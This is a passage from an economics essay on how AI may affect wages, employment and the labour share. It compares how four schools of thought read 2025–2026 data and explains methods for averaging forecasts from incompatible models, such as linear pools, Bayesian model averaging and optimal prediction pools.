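Part of the rise in average pay may come from a change in who is employed. Suppose a firm has five juniors who earn 50 and five seniors who earn 100, so average pay is 75. If it doesn't replace two juniors who leave, average pay rises to about 81, although nobody got a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid some of this problem by comparing people of similar age, and find that base pay has hardly adjusted.

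*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the asset manager Apollo, found the opposite. Among 321 occupations, those where people use AI most had 6.7% slower real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable job losses. The effect was largest for the lowest earners. The two results can't both describe the same occupations, but the researchers measured exposure differently. Davis used an index of what AI could do, and Edlich and Slok used records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do.

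### When no effect fits two theories

In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (November 2026), Esposito and Zhang looked at jobs created and lost at US workplaces up to the first quarter of 2026. They found that industries more exposed to language models did no better or worse than others.

That is also what their model predicts. If AI arrived all at once, the hours people work for pay would fall by 4.6%. If the same gain were spread over seven years, hours would dip by only a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years. That dip is too small to detect in the data, so the result fits both slow adoption and no effect.

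They also argue that official figures record lost jobs sooner than new ones, because new jobs often come from firms that take years to grow. From 1982 to 1998, as computers spread, new US firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms had a net loss of nearly a million a year. By 1998, 42% of all employees worked at firms founded in 1978 or later. A forecaster who had looked only at existing firms would have predicted a large fall in employment.

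### The US economy in late 2026

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4.0%, as the labour force shrank by 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026).

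The labour force is about 170 million people. If the missing million were still looking for work, the unemployment rate would be about 4.6%. But many of them may have retired or left the country.

Analysts read the report in opposite ways. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quotes, called it very strong because he thinks almost everyone who wants a job has one, so firms can't find people to hire. His reading treats labour supply as the limit on output, as a neoclassical model does. A Post Keynesian could see the same figures as a sign of weak spending, with fewer vacancies and discouraged people who stop looking for work.

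The economist Dean Baker offered a third reading, reported in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). He said that with net immigration near zero, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising.

Wage growth counts against Weinberg's view. When firms compete for scarce workers, wages usually rise faster than prices, but hourly wages rose by 3% over the year and prices by 3.7%. But prices may have risen for other reasons, such as the cost of imports.

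The same two numbers help estimate the change in the labour share, which is roughly real hourly pay divided by output per hour. Real pay fell by about 0.7%. If output per hour had stayed the same, a labour share of 60% would have fallen to 59.6%, and each 1% rise in output per hour would have lowered it by about 0.6 points more. This estimate is rough because it leaves out benefits such as health insurance, and because consumer prices can rise faster than the prices of what firms sell.

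### The investment boom as evidence

Rainey credits AI investment with helping US manufacturing add 13,000 jobs in November, and construction added 8,000. If the boom draws workers and money away from other industries, as neoclassical economists expect, interest rates should be high. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) does name high interest rates and inflation as reasons why employers may be holding back. A Post Keynesian would expect those other industries to be weak even without the boom, and the boom to be keeping total spending up.

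Wray's figures on the boom's contribution to US growth in early 2025 fit both accounts. To decide between them, economists would need to know whether the other industries were short of workers and credit or short of customers, which they could learn by surveying firms.

The borrowing behind the boom doesn't help decide between the schools either, because a neoclassical economist could share Wray's worry that some lenders have misjudged the risk. The two economists would disagree about whether lower interest rates could restore hiring after a crash.

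Profits are also hard to interpret because the firms that use AI and the suppliers that own it can earn different returns. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports, from a survey of US executives, that most firms rent AI from suppliers and have added little capital of their own. Suppose a supplier in the invented economy owns the AI system, worth 20, and rents it out for 6 a year, of which 4 covers wear. If firms sell 100 and pay wages of 48, they keep 46 after rent on machines worth 140, a return of 33%. The supplier earns 2 on 20, or 10%. The combined return is 30%.

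Testing a Marxian claim about the rate of profit, or a neoclassical claim that the return on capital goes back to its usual level, requires the combined figure for the firms that use AI and their supplier. Profitability appears to have risen from 28.6% to 33% if only the firms that use AI are counted, and AI looks like a poor investment if only the supplier is.

### Can a falling labour share raise wages?

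Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a lower labour share is more likely to raise wages than to reduce them. They start from a definition:

average wage = labour share × output per worker

If automation cuts the labour share from 60% to 57%, wages still rise as long as output per worker grows by more than 5.3% (60 ÷ 57 = 1.053). In the neoclassical run of the invented economy, the two effects cancelled out and wages stayed the same.

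Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. They estimate that the labour share is above this level in all twelve rich countries they studied. For the United States, a 1% fall in the labour share goes with a 2.4% rise in wages. They attribute 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share.

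The definition is beyond dispute, but the estimates are fragile. In the simplest version of their equation, the effect of the labour share on wages depends on the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so a change of units can reverse the effect, which should not happen. They measure capital in dollars, and at about 220 dollars per hour worked, a lower labour share raises wages. In thousands of dollars, the same capital is 0.22, its logarithm is negative, and a lower labour share reduces wages.

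Autor and Kausik add that if the labour share falls because firms have gained market power and charge more, wages fall too. Post Keynesians and institutionalists worry about this case.

### Four readings of the same figures

If the labour share fell to a record low in a year of strong growth, each school would have an explanation, and the invented economy can produce such a year in several ways.

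A neoclassical economist sees an economy that is adjusting. Owners of capital gain first, and wages catch up as investors build more machines.

A Post Keynesian suspects that investment is keeping demand up. In the Post Keynesian run, the economy booms with a labour share of 48% in the year when firms pay for the AI system, and the slump follows a year later.

In the Marxian account, if real wages don't change, the labour share in value terms falls to 48% and the rate of exploitation rises from 67% to 108%. The growth comes from owners reinvesting their larger profits.

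An institutionalist attributes labour's record-low share of output to workers' weak bargaining power. On this view, workers would have kept 60% of output with the same machine if a law had shortened the working week without cutting pay, so the low share reflects American labour law more than AI.

All four explanations fit the figures for that one year, so we can't choose between them using those figures alone. They differ in what they imply would happen next, and in a country with different rules.

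### How a school survives a failed forecast

When a forecast fails, economists can keep their school's core assumptions by blaming a side assumption, such as one about how fast firms adopt AI or how much the government spends.

When a forecast fails, blaming the side assumption is often reasonable. Suppose an economist is 90% sure of the commitment and, independently, 60% sure that firms will adopt AI within three years. If the forecast comes true when both are right and fails otherwise, it has a 46% chance of failing. This includes a 36% chance that only the adoption assumption is wrong and a 6% chance that only the commitment is wrong. After the failure, the economist should be 78% sure of the commitment (36 ÷ 46) and only 13% sure of fast adoption (6 ÷ 46).

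The excuse becomes less credible each time the economist uses it. After three failures, each blamed on a new side assumption that had looked 60% likely, confidence in the commitment should fall to 37%. An economist who began 99% sure would still be about 50% sure after five such failures. Schools rarely face five clear failures on one question, which helps explain why they last so long.

Economists can make a failed forecast harder to excuse by naming their side assumptions in advance and measuring each one. If surveys show that firms adopted AI as fast as the forecast assumed, slow adoption cannot explain the error. Esposito and Zhang's result shows why measuring adoption matters. Employment figures would be the same whether AI had no effect on jobs or firms had only started to use it, so economists need adoption data to tell the two explanations apart.

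### What would separate the schools

The table lists observations by how soon they could be available. "No test" marks those for which all four schools expect the same result, so they cannot be used to choose between the schools.

| What to watch | When | Neoclassical | Post Keynesian | Marxian | Institutionalist | Reading in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring of young people in exposed jobs (no test) | Now | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | US employment 19% behind; hiring down in France |
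| Output during the AI investment boom (no test) | Now | Grows | Grows | Grows | Grows | Boom supplied 40% of US growth in early 2025 |
| Labour share where workers have little power (no test) | 1–5 years | Falls at first | Falls | Falls | Falls | US hourly pay up 3%, prices up 3.7% |
| Employment after the boom ends and interest rates fall | 2–3 years after | Recovers | Stays low unless government spends more | Recovers after bankruptcies and wage cuts | Depends on labour law and benefits | Boom continues |
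| Countries with similar AI use and different labour laws | 5 years | Similar employment | Differs with public spending | Differs with workers' strength | Differs with the law | Young people lose ground in the US, France and Denmark |
| Young people who missed out on exposed jobs | 5–10 years | Work in other occupations at normal pay | Many lack work if spending is weak | Work for lower pay | Differs by country | Other jobs up 10%, but total employment at ages 22–25 down 2% |
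| Return on capital, AI users and suppliers together | 5–10 years | Back to its usual level | Follows owners' spending and investment | Falls if wages keep pace with productivity | Depends on bargaining | Global profits growing faster in the 2020s |

The best-documented finding, the gap for young workers, does not help decide between the schools, because any of them can explain why firms hire fewer beginners when AI does beginners' work. The gap still matters to those workers and to governments.

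The comparison between countries is the furthest along of the real tests, and so far it gives institutionalists little support. Denmark makes hiring and firing easy, much as the United States does, while French law protects permanent staff more strongly. Yet young people in jobs exposed to AI have lost ground in all three countries. Institutionalists can reply that it is too early to judge, because firms have mostly stopped hiring rather than dismissed people, and labour law matters most for dismissals.

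An end to the boom would be more informative than any other event in the table, unless governments responded with large deficits while central banks cut rates. If both happened, as they might in a severe slump, a recovery would fit the neoclassical and Post Keynesian forecasts equally well.

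## In what sense the models cannot be reconciled

When the AI investment boom ends, economists can compare employment with what each school forecast. What they learn will depend on whether the forecasts differ because economists disagree about a number, about closure, or about what a word means.

### Numbers, closures and meanings

Data can settle a disagreement about a number, such as the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour, at least in principle. If the price of AI halves, firms' spending on AI relative to wages doubles with an elasticity of 2 and falls by about 30% with an elasticity of 0.5. Anyone with the firms' accounts can see which happened, and economists on either side can accept the answer without giving up a commitment of their paradigm.

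In a disagreement about closure, one economist assumes what the other calculates. The table shows this for four runs of the invented economy.

| | Neoclassical | Post Keynesian | Marxian, real wage stays the same | Institutionalist, shorter hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with jobs | 100 (assumed) | 68 (result) | 80 (result) | 100 (result) |
| Output | 112 (result) | 85 (result) | 100 (assumed) | 100 (assumed) |
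| Spending by owners and firms | 52 (result) | 44 (assumed) | 52 (result) | 40 (result) |
| Wage per worker | 0.60 (result) | 0.60 (assumed) | 0.60 (assumed) | 0.60 (assumed) |

A Post Keynesian reading the first column will ask why owners and firms would spend 52 instead of 44, and a neoclassical economist reading the second will ask why the 32 people without work don't offer to work for less. Similarly, Pollitt notes that in Post Keynesian economics a few people can accumulate so much wealth that growth stops, but neoclassical economists assume this can't happen.

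Evidence can still count for or against a closure. Mainly Macro's *Economics Rules by Dani Rodrik* (2016) gives an example from recessions. If employment falls because people choose not to work, a model in which markets clear may fit. If firms are laying off people who want to stay, a Keynesian model fits better. With AI, layoffs alone would not show which model fits, because every school expects some. Layoffs in jobs that AI can't do would be more useful evidence. In the Post Keynesian run, these are the 12 job losses beyond the 20 that AI causes directly.

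Rival schools can accept the same figures and still disagree about what they mean. Suppose the AI system costs 28 instead of 20, or 5.6 a year, and firms still sell 100.

| At the old prices | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Profits, less the cost of the AI system | 40 | 46.4 |
| Machines and materials | 140 | 168 |
| Wages | 60 | 48 |
| Profits ÷ machines and materials | 28.6% | 27.6% |
| Profits ÷ machines, materials and wages | 20% | 21.5% |

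A neoclassical economist can report that AI has made capital less profitable while a Marxian economist reports the opposite, and both can be right, because Marx counts wages as part of capital. They can end this dispute by writing out their formulas. The Cambridge critique of capital is harder to resolve this way, because its proponents question whether anyone can measure capital separately from wages and interest rates.

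The schools' meanings of "unemployment" are harder to reconcile than their meanings of "profit". According to Spencer, neoclassical economists count all time away from work as leisure, whether a person is rich or poor, employed or unemployed. If 20 people turn down jobs at a third of their old pay, a neoclassical economist can therefore say they have chosen leisure. A Post Keynesian would call them involuntarily unemployed, and a Marxian would add that they hold down everyone else's wages.

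Other disputes about AI divide in the same way.

| Dispute | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How much of their savings firms pass on to customers | Number | Prices in industries that adopt AI |
| How quickly displaced workers change occupation | Number | Records that follow the same people for years |
| Whether everyone finds work in the long run | Closure | Employment after the boom ends and interest rates fall |
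| Whether saving determines investment or the reverse | Closure | What firms do when households start to save more |
| Whether full automation ends profit | Meaning | Nothing, since all agree on what the owners receive |
| Whether a basic income makes up for a lost job | Meaning of "work" | Studies of well-being, in part |

### Theories without a common measure

In mathematics, two lengths are incommensurable if no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both, as with the side and diagonal of a square. In 1962 the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend applied the word to scientific theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*.

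Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* gives three reasons why supporters of rival paradigms, the frameworks within which scientists work, are always "at least slightly at cross-purposes".

- They disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. Many scientists rejected Newton's mechanics because it did not explain what causes gravity.
- They use the same words differently. Astronomers who followed Ptolemy called the sun a planet but not the earth, and those who followed Copernicus did the opposite.
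- They see different things in the same place. Where one physicist saw a weight falling slowly on a string, another saw a pendulum.

The schools of economics fit this description fairly well. A Marxian expects a theory to explain why profit exists, and an institutionalist expects it to explain who made the rules. Most neoclassical models of AI take owners and laws as given, so a Marxian could accept every figure in such a model and still think it left out the main question. Kuhn wrote mostly about the natural sciences, where one paradigm eventually replaces another, but he noted that students of social science face several incommensurable solutions at once and have to judge between them.

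Incommensurable theories can still be compared, just as the diagonal of a square is plainly longer than its side even though no common unit measures both exactly. Kuhn's critics accused him of making the choice between theories irrational. He replied in a postscript that scientists have good reasons for their choices, such as accuracy and simplicity, but "there is no neutral algorithm for theory-choice" because they weigh these reasons differently. Rival groups can learn to translate each other's theories, and each can usually point to a few results that both groups describe in the same words but only its own theory can explain.

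Kuhn thus leaves room for comparing forecasts. He lists accurate prediction, especially of quantities, among the best ways to tell a later theory from an earlier one. But he points out that Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's. Astronomers adopted Copernicus's system partly because Johannes Kepler produced much better tables of planetary positions decades later. By the same reasoning, a school of economics could forecast badly for ten years and still have the better theory.

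Feyerabend thought that a single experiment could decide between incommensurable theories if one predicted something the other could not explain. His example was Brownian motion, the random movement of tiny particles in a liquid. Einstein predicted its pattern by treating heat as the motion of molecules, and the older theory of heat could not explain it. A slump that starts with AI layoffs and spreads to jobs AI can't do would be a similar test. Korinek and colleagues' model can't produce such a slump, so economists who use the model would need to add something to explain it.

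### When an excuse is legitimate

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, objected that Kuhn had turned scientific change into a "mystical conversion", and looked for a rule instead. He suggested judging a series of theories, which he called a research programme, rather than one theory at a time. Each programme has a hard core of assumptions that its supporters have decided not to blame when a prediction fails, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they change instead. A school's paradigm commitment is part of its hard core.

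Lakatos illustrated this with an imaginary planet that strays from the path Newton's theory predicts. A Newtonian suggests that a small unknown planet is pulling it off course, and asks for a bigger telescope. If the telescope shows nothing, the Newtonian suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding the small planet, and asks for a satellite to look for the cloud. If the satellite finds no cloud, the Newtonian suggests that its instruments are at fault, and still doesn't blame the law of gravity.

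Lakatos did not consider this dishonest, because each excuse leads to a new prediction that astronomers can check. He called a programme progressive if every new version predicts more than the one before and some of the new predictions come true. If supporters only reinterpret their words to remove a contradiction, he called it degenerating.

The rule helps to sort the excuses economists might make for failed forecasts about AI. Suppose a neoclassical economist forecasts that displaced workers will find jobs, and after three years many have not. Blaming slow retraining leads to a new prediction, that people whose skills suit growing occupations will find work first, but saying only that those still out of work must prefer leisure leads to none. A Post Keynesian who says that building data centres has prevented a slump is predicting that employment will fall when the building stops. A Marxian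 who says that cheaper machines have kept the rate of profit steady can check equipment prices.

Under this rule, economists would judge a school by a series of forecasts, since its first model may be wrong by design. Newton began with a single planet circling a fixed sun, although his own laws imply that the planet also moves the sun. He then added the missing pieces in a planned order. GATE's forecast of 23% growth in 2027 may come from a similarly early model, since Epoch AI already knows that GATE leaves out robots.

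Lakatos's rule sets no deadline, because it requires new predictions to come true only "intermittently". He says this leaves room for dogmatic loyalty within reason. A school can therefore always claim that its next success is on the way. Economists could fix this by giving a date for that success when they make the claim.

### Choosing a model to fit the situation

Dani Rodrik (2015), in *Economists vs Economics*, compares models to maps. A cyclist and a train passenger need different maps of the same city, and neither map is false. In *Second thoughts on economics rules*, Rodrik writes that economists rarely reject a model, because one that works badly now may be useful later. Keynesian models were little help with the supply shocks of the 1970s, so economists built models of well-functioning markets and people who plan far ahead. After the financial crisis, when spending was too low, those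 models were of little use and Keynesian models became relevant again.

On this view, economists should not ask whether the neoclassical or the Post Keynesian model of AI is true. They should ask which one fits a given country and year. Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni (2018), in *Modeling model selection in model pluralism*, set out Rodrik's method in three steps:

1. List the plausible models.
2. Find each model's critical assumptions, meaning those that would change the conclusion if they were more realistic. A tax raises the price of cigarettes however many tobacco firms there are, so the number of firms is not critical.
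3. Check the critical assumptions, the mechanism and the model's predictions against evidence.

The neoclassical model assumes that firms can sell everything they make, and this assumption is critical to its forecasts for AI. A government could check it by looking at idle machines and unfilled vacancies. Many vacancies and busy factories would favour the neoclassical model, and the reverse would favour the Post Keynesian one.

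Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni show when the method fails to pick one model. The list may be too long, every assumption may turn out to be critical, or the evidence may be too thin. There may also be too many checks to carry out, since one of Rodrik's own examples involves 24 distinctions. Rodrik accepts the problem but replies that models still help economists agree on what they disagree about. He is also unsure whether to pick one model or combine several, and he combines models of trade, technology and institutions to explain the rise in US inequality.

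Rodrik's approach of choosing the model that fits the circumstances is harder to apply to forecasts, because nobody can observe the economy of 2035 and AI may itself change which model fits. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, for example, the central bank can keep everyone in work before AI spreads, but afterwards spending limits output. Rodrik's approach also isn't neutral between the schools. Post Keynesians think that spending determines output in the long run everywhere, so they would not agree that their model applies only in bad years.

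### Keeping several schools

Sheila Dow's *Structured pluralism* (2004) defends the schools. She sees them as a provisional structure, and as communities that each use language in their own way. Economists from different schools who want to understand one another have to learn how each school uses its terms.

Dow's pluralism calls for several approaches to economics, but a limited number. Dow argues that knowledge grows within communities, and that economists could not communicate if each had a private paradigm. For AI, this would mean that some economists work out in detail what happens if spending falls short, while others study the effects of technology or bargaining power in similar detail. Economists who tried to hold all these views at once might develop none of them as far.

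One objection to having several schools is that they may stop listening to one another. Jackson, in *Strategic Pluralism and Monism in Heterodox Economics*, observes that economists outside the mainstream often call for pluralism, but that their own schools appear self-contained. Graebner and Strunk (2020) discuss other criticisms of pluralism in *Pluralism in economics*. A government faces a further difficulty, because it could accept the case for having several schools and still not know which forecast to use.

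### Why the labels mislead

The labels "neoclassical" and "Post Keynesian" are also a weaker guide to a forecast than one might expect. Cambridge Econometrics' E3ME and its neoclassical counterpart, GEM-E3-FiT, are now both hybrids. The company says large models last because their builders keep learning from one another.

Korinek and colleagues use one neoclassical model to estimate how much AI could raise US output in 2030, and their estimates range from 1.6% to 32%. Readers can therefore infer little about the size of the effect from a model's label alone. Fornaro and Wolf use mainstream methods, yet they get a slump that matches Kalecki's equation.

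The schools still disagree despite borrowing from each other. E3ME and GEM-E3-FiT had been converging for years, yet they forecast effects of opposite sign in all five automation scenarios. Forecasters would tell readers more by listing what their model holds fixed than by naming its school.

### What survives translation

When a model includes both a shortfall in spending and the forces that could correct it, part of the dispute about closure becomes a dispute about how strong those forces are. In the Post Keynesian run, owners and firms would have to spend 21 more for everyone to have a job. If they spend 7 more for each percentage point that the central bank cuts from interest rates, a three-point cut is enough. If they spend only 1 more per point, the cut would have to be 21 points, which no central bank could make.

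Economists can estimate how strongly firms respond to interest rates, but they may not agree on how far to trust the estimate. A neoclassical economist would expect firms in the 2030s to respond much as they did before. A Post Keynesian would reply that firms' response depends on what they expect to sell, and that nobody can calculate the odds of a future without precedent. This disagreement remains even when the models are translated into common terms, because it is about whether the past is a guide to the future.

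Some disagreements about meaning also remain, such as whether owners' income in a fully automated economy counts as surplus value. The answer to that question doesn't affect forecasts. Whether people without work have lost something besides their pay doesn't affect forecasts of employment either, though it matters a great deal to a government.

Economists with incompatible theories can still forecast the same measured quantity if they agree on a date and a definition that doesn't depend on any of their theories. The number of people with jobs is a better choice than the unemployment rate, and money profits are better than surplus value.

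Suppose a neoclassical economist forecasts that 100 people in the invented economy will have jobs in ten years, a Post Keynesian forecasts 68 and a Marxian 80. If the number turns out to be 85, the Marxian is off by 5, the neoclassical economist by 15 and the Post Keynesian by 17. The other two can accept this ranking without accepting the Marxian claim that profit comes from labour. The Marxian's forecast also assumes that firms go on selling 100 units. Marxian theory doesn't require that assumption, so the forecast's accuracy is partly due to a guess about sales.

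## Averaging forecasts from incompatible models

Once economists forecast the same measured quantity for the same date, anyone can combine their forecasts into one. Karger and colleagues did this for the US economy with answers from 69 economists, 52 specialists at AI companies and policy institutes, 401 members of the public, and 38 superforecasters, who are people who did exceptionally well in past forecasting tournaments.

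Participants answered between October 2025 and February 2026 and took eight hours on average. They gave a best guess for 2030 and for 2050. On the main questions, they also gave a low value that they thought the result had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high value that they thought it had a 10% chance of exceeding. They then answered again for three scenarios of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%.

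The median is the middle forecast when all are put in order. For growth up to 2030, the median was 2.5% a year among economists, AI specialists and superforecasters, and 2.4% among the public. Most government agencies and private forecasters expect about 2%. The table gives the economists' medians for 2050.

| | 2025 (2023 for wealth) | 2050, all things considered | 2050, after rapid AI progress |
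|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth of GDP | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| Labour share in businesses outside farming | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth owned by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |

Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI, or roughly half of the fall in participation after rapid progress. Most of the rest would happen anyway, since the economists expect participation to fall to 59% even if AI progress is slow.

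Each row is a separate median, so perhaps no economist holds all the views in a column. Suppose three economists forecast growth of 5%, 3.5% and 2%, and participation of 45%, 60% and 55% respectively. The medians are 3.5% and 55%, a pair that none of them forecast. The survey had a similar pattern. Sixteen economists expected growth of at least 5% by 2030 if AI progress was rapid. In that scenario, their median forecast for participation in 2050 was 47%, compared with 58% among the other economists.

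### What the economists disagree about

Variance measures how widely possible results spread around their average. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' probabilities and split the variance of the pooled forecast into four parts.

| Share of the variance | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own doubt about the economy in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
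| Disagreement between economists about the economy in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own doubt about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Two economists might both expect growth of 6% with rapid AI progress and 2% without it. If one puts the chance of rapid progress at 40% and the other at 10%, they forecast 3.6% and 2.4%. The last row of the table covers this kind of disagreement, which is small. At least 98% of the disagreement between economists is about what a given level of AI would do to the economy.

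The calculation is weakened because Karger and colleagues had to treat slow and moderate progress as one scenario, since participants gave low and high values only for the rapid scenario and for the future as a whole. Disagreement about whether slow or moderate progress is likelier therefore counts as disagreement about the economy, but it can't account for much. Median growth in 2030 is 2.0% with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress, so an economist who gives slow progress a 60% chance instead of 17%, the upper and lower quartiles of the sample, would forecast only about a quarter of a percentage point less growth. Within the rapid scenario alone, the middle half of the economists' forecasts runs from 2.9% to 4.5%.

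Participants may also have interpreted the same label differently. Someone who imagined "rapid progress" mainly as better software would expect less growth than someone who also imagined capable robots. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that participants' written explanations mostly departed from the scenarios in the same direction, towards faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

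A second survey supports this, at least for 2030. In February 2026 the economists on another expert panel gave rapid progress a median chance of 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey, but their median forecast for growth up to 2030 in that scenario was slightly lower, at 3.0% compared with 3.3%. For 2050 they forecast 4.0%, half a point more than the economists in the main survey.

### Which schools the median contains

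The schools disagree about the effect of capable AI on the economy. The survey can't show whether the schools cause the disagreement, because the published description of the economists lists their age, experience, location, publications and citations but not their school.

The way Karger and colleagues recruited their participants suggests that most are neoclassical in the broad sense. They searched a database for much-cited papers on technological change, innovation and economic growth, and invited staff from the 100 highest-ranked economics departments. They also invited Nobel laureates and other prominent economists, but only two of these are in the final sample. Every participant had a doctorate in economics or a related field, and either a minimum number of citations or a post at a top-100 institution.

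Journals classify papers with subject codes, including separate ones for Post Keynesian, Marxian and institutionalist work. The search did not use those codes, although it could still find a Marxian economist who had written about technology. The highest-ranked departments employ few economists from these three schools.

Some participants did cite weak spending. An economist who forecast growth of 1.5% wrote that output can rise only if demand rises with it, and that greater inequality would limit how much demand could rise. Another expected growth of 3.5% in 2050 after rapid AI progress, but saw a 10% chance that output would be shrinking by at least 2% a year because consumer spending had collapsed. Neither is necessarily a Post Keynesian, since mainstream models such as Fornaro and Wolf's can also produce a slump.

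The median would barely reflect such views even if more economists held them. Suppose 9 of the 69 economists were Post Keynesians and all forecast less growth than the other 60, who were neoclassical. The median, which is the 35th-lowest forecast, would then be the 26th-lowest neoclassical forecast instead of one near the 30th. It would be the same whether the nine expected slow growth or a depression.

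Karger and colleagues corrected for experience and location because the economists who took part were less experienced and more often European than those invited. The correction gave one economist 13 times as much weight as another. It lowered the median forecast for growth in 2050 under rapid AI progress from 4.0% to 3.5%, and for labor force participation from 58% to 55%. Correcting for school of thought might matter as much, but would require asking economists which school they belong to.

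### Averaging numbers and averaging probabilities

A linear pool is a weighted average of several probability forecasts. If model 1 gives an outcome *y* the probability p₁(*y*), model 2 gives it p₂(*y*) and so on, the pool gives it

p(*y*) = w₁p₁(*y*) + w₂p₂(*y*) + … + wₙpₙ(*y*)

where the weights w are zero or more and add up to 1.

Suppose a boom model forecasts that AI will raise output by 5% and a slump model forecasts that it will lower output by 5%. A government gives the boom model a weight of 0.7 and the slump model 0.3. The average forecast is

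0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × (−5%) = 2%

A result near 2% is very unlikely under both models. Suppose each model gives about a two-thirds chance to a result within one percentage point of its forecast, with errors that follow a bell curve. The boom model then gives a 2.3% chance to a result between 1% and 3%, and the slump model gives it practically none. The pool gives it 0.7 × 2.3%, or 1.6%.

The pooled forecast is sound. It gives a 70% chance of a result near 5% and a 30% chance of one near −5%, with almost nothing in between. Problems arise when forecasters reduce it to one number or average something other than probabilities. They often combine the low, middle and high values from each model, and the result depends heavily on the method they use.

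| Method | Low value | Middle value | High value | Chance that output falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | −5.4% | 4.4% | 6.1% | 30% |
| Weighted average of each value | 0.7% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 2% |
| Weighted median of each value | 3.7% | 5.0% | 6.3% | Almost 0% |

Averaging the boom and slump models' values produces a confident forecast of the one outcome that both models rule out. Taking the weighted median of each value reproduces the boom model, which has more than half of the weight, so the slump model has no effect on the forecast.

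Karger and colleagues use the weighted median of each value for their main results, partly because of evidence that it gives more accurate forecasts. They also report a linear pool to show disagreement. For growth in 2050 after rapid AI progress, the median method gives a range of 1% to 7%, while the top of the pool's range is 8.4%. The pool also gives a 14% chance that labor force participation will be below 45%, which would mean that tens of millions of Americans had left the workforce.

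Some of the survey's answers have two peaks. Ten superforecasters expected growth of at least 5% by 2030 after rapid progress, and their median forecast for participation in 2050 was 30%. The median for the other 22 who answered was 59%. The average of the two medians, weighted by group size, is 50%. But the middle half of forecasts ran from 25% to 36% in the first group and from 54% to 61% in the second, so 50% represents neither group.

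Karger and colleagues cite statistical research showing that a linear pool of well-calibrated forecasts is badly calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. Suppose two economists both start by giving a recession a 50% chance, and each then finds separate evidence that raises it to 80%. The pool gives 80%. But each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by four, so together they raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. Pools are often too cautious because averaging doesn't combine the forecasters' separate evidence.

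### Bayesian model averaging

The 0.7 and 0.3 in the example were invented. Bayesian model averaging calculates weights from the models' past performance, using the rule of probability named after Thomas Bayes:

weight of a model = its prior probability × the probability it gave to the past data ÷ the sum of the same product over all the listed models

The prior probability is how likely the economist thought the model was before looking at the data. Statisticians compare models over many periods using the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what then happened, so a higher score is better.

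Suppose one model's log score is better than another's by an average of 0.05 per quarter. This small lead is roughly the difference between giving the actual result a probability of 21% and giving it 20%. After 100 quarters, or 25 years, the leads add up to 5, so the better model has given the whole record a probability e⁵ ≈ 148 times as high. If the two started with equal prior probabilities, the better model's weight is now 148 ÷ 149, or 99.3%.

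| Quarters of data | Weight of the better model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 73% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99.3% |
| 200 | 99.995% |

This conclusion is right if one of the two models is true, because the data are then 148 times as likely under one as under the other. The calculation assumes that one of them is true, since it divides 100% of the probability among the listed models and leaves none for the possibility that they are all wrong.

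Suppose the true chance of a jump in unemployment is 20% each quarter, and unemployment jumps in 20 of 100 quarters. A full-employment model gives a jump a 10% chance every quarter, and a weak-spending model gives it 40%. The full-employment model has the better log score, by 0.047 a quarter, so Bayesian model averaging gives it 99% of the weight. The combined forecast is a 10.3% chance of a jump next quarter, about half the true figure. More data would make the forecast worse by moving it closer to 10%.

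### Weights for models that are all wrong

An optimal prediction pool drops the assumption that one model is true. It is a linear pool whose weights are the ones that would have given the combined forecast the best score in the past. In symbols, the weights maximise

log[w₁p₁(y₁) + w₂p₂(y₁) + …] + log[w₁p₁(y₂) + w₂p₂(y₂) + …] + …

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the results in each past period. In the unemployment example, the best weights are two-thirds for the full-employment model and one-third for the weak-spending model. The combined forecast is then ⅔ × 10% + ⅓ × 40% = 20%, which is correct even though neither model is.

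Geweke and Amisano (2011) found in *Optimal prediction pools* that this difference is general. With enough data, Bayesian model averaging puts all its weight on a single model, whereas the best pool typically keeps several. When they pooled six models of returns on the S&P 500, an index of US shares, some models that were clearly inferior by the usual measures still received a positive weight. This can happen when a model does worse on average but better at certain times, as the weak-spending model does in the quarters when unemployment jumps.

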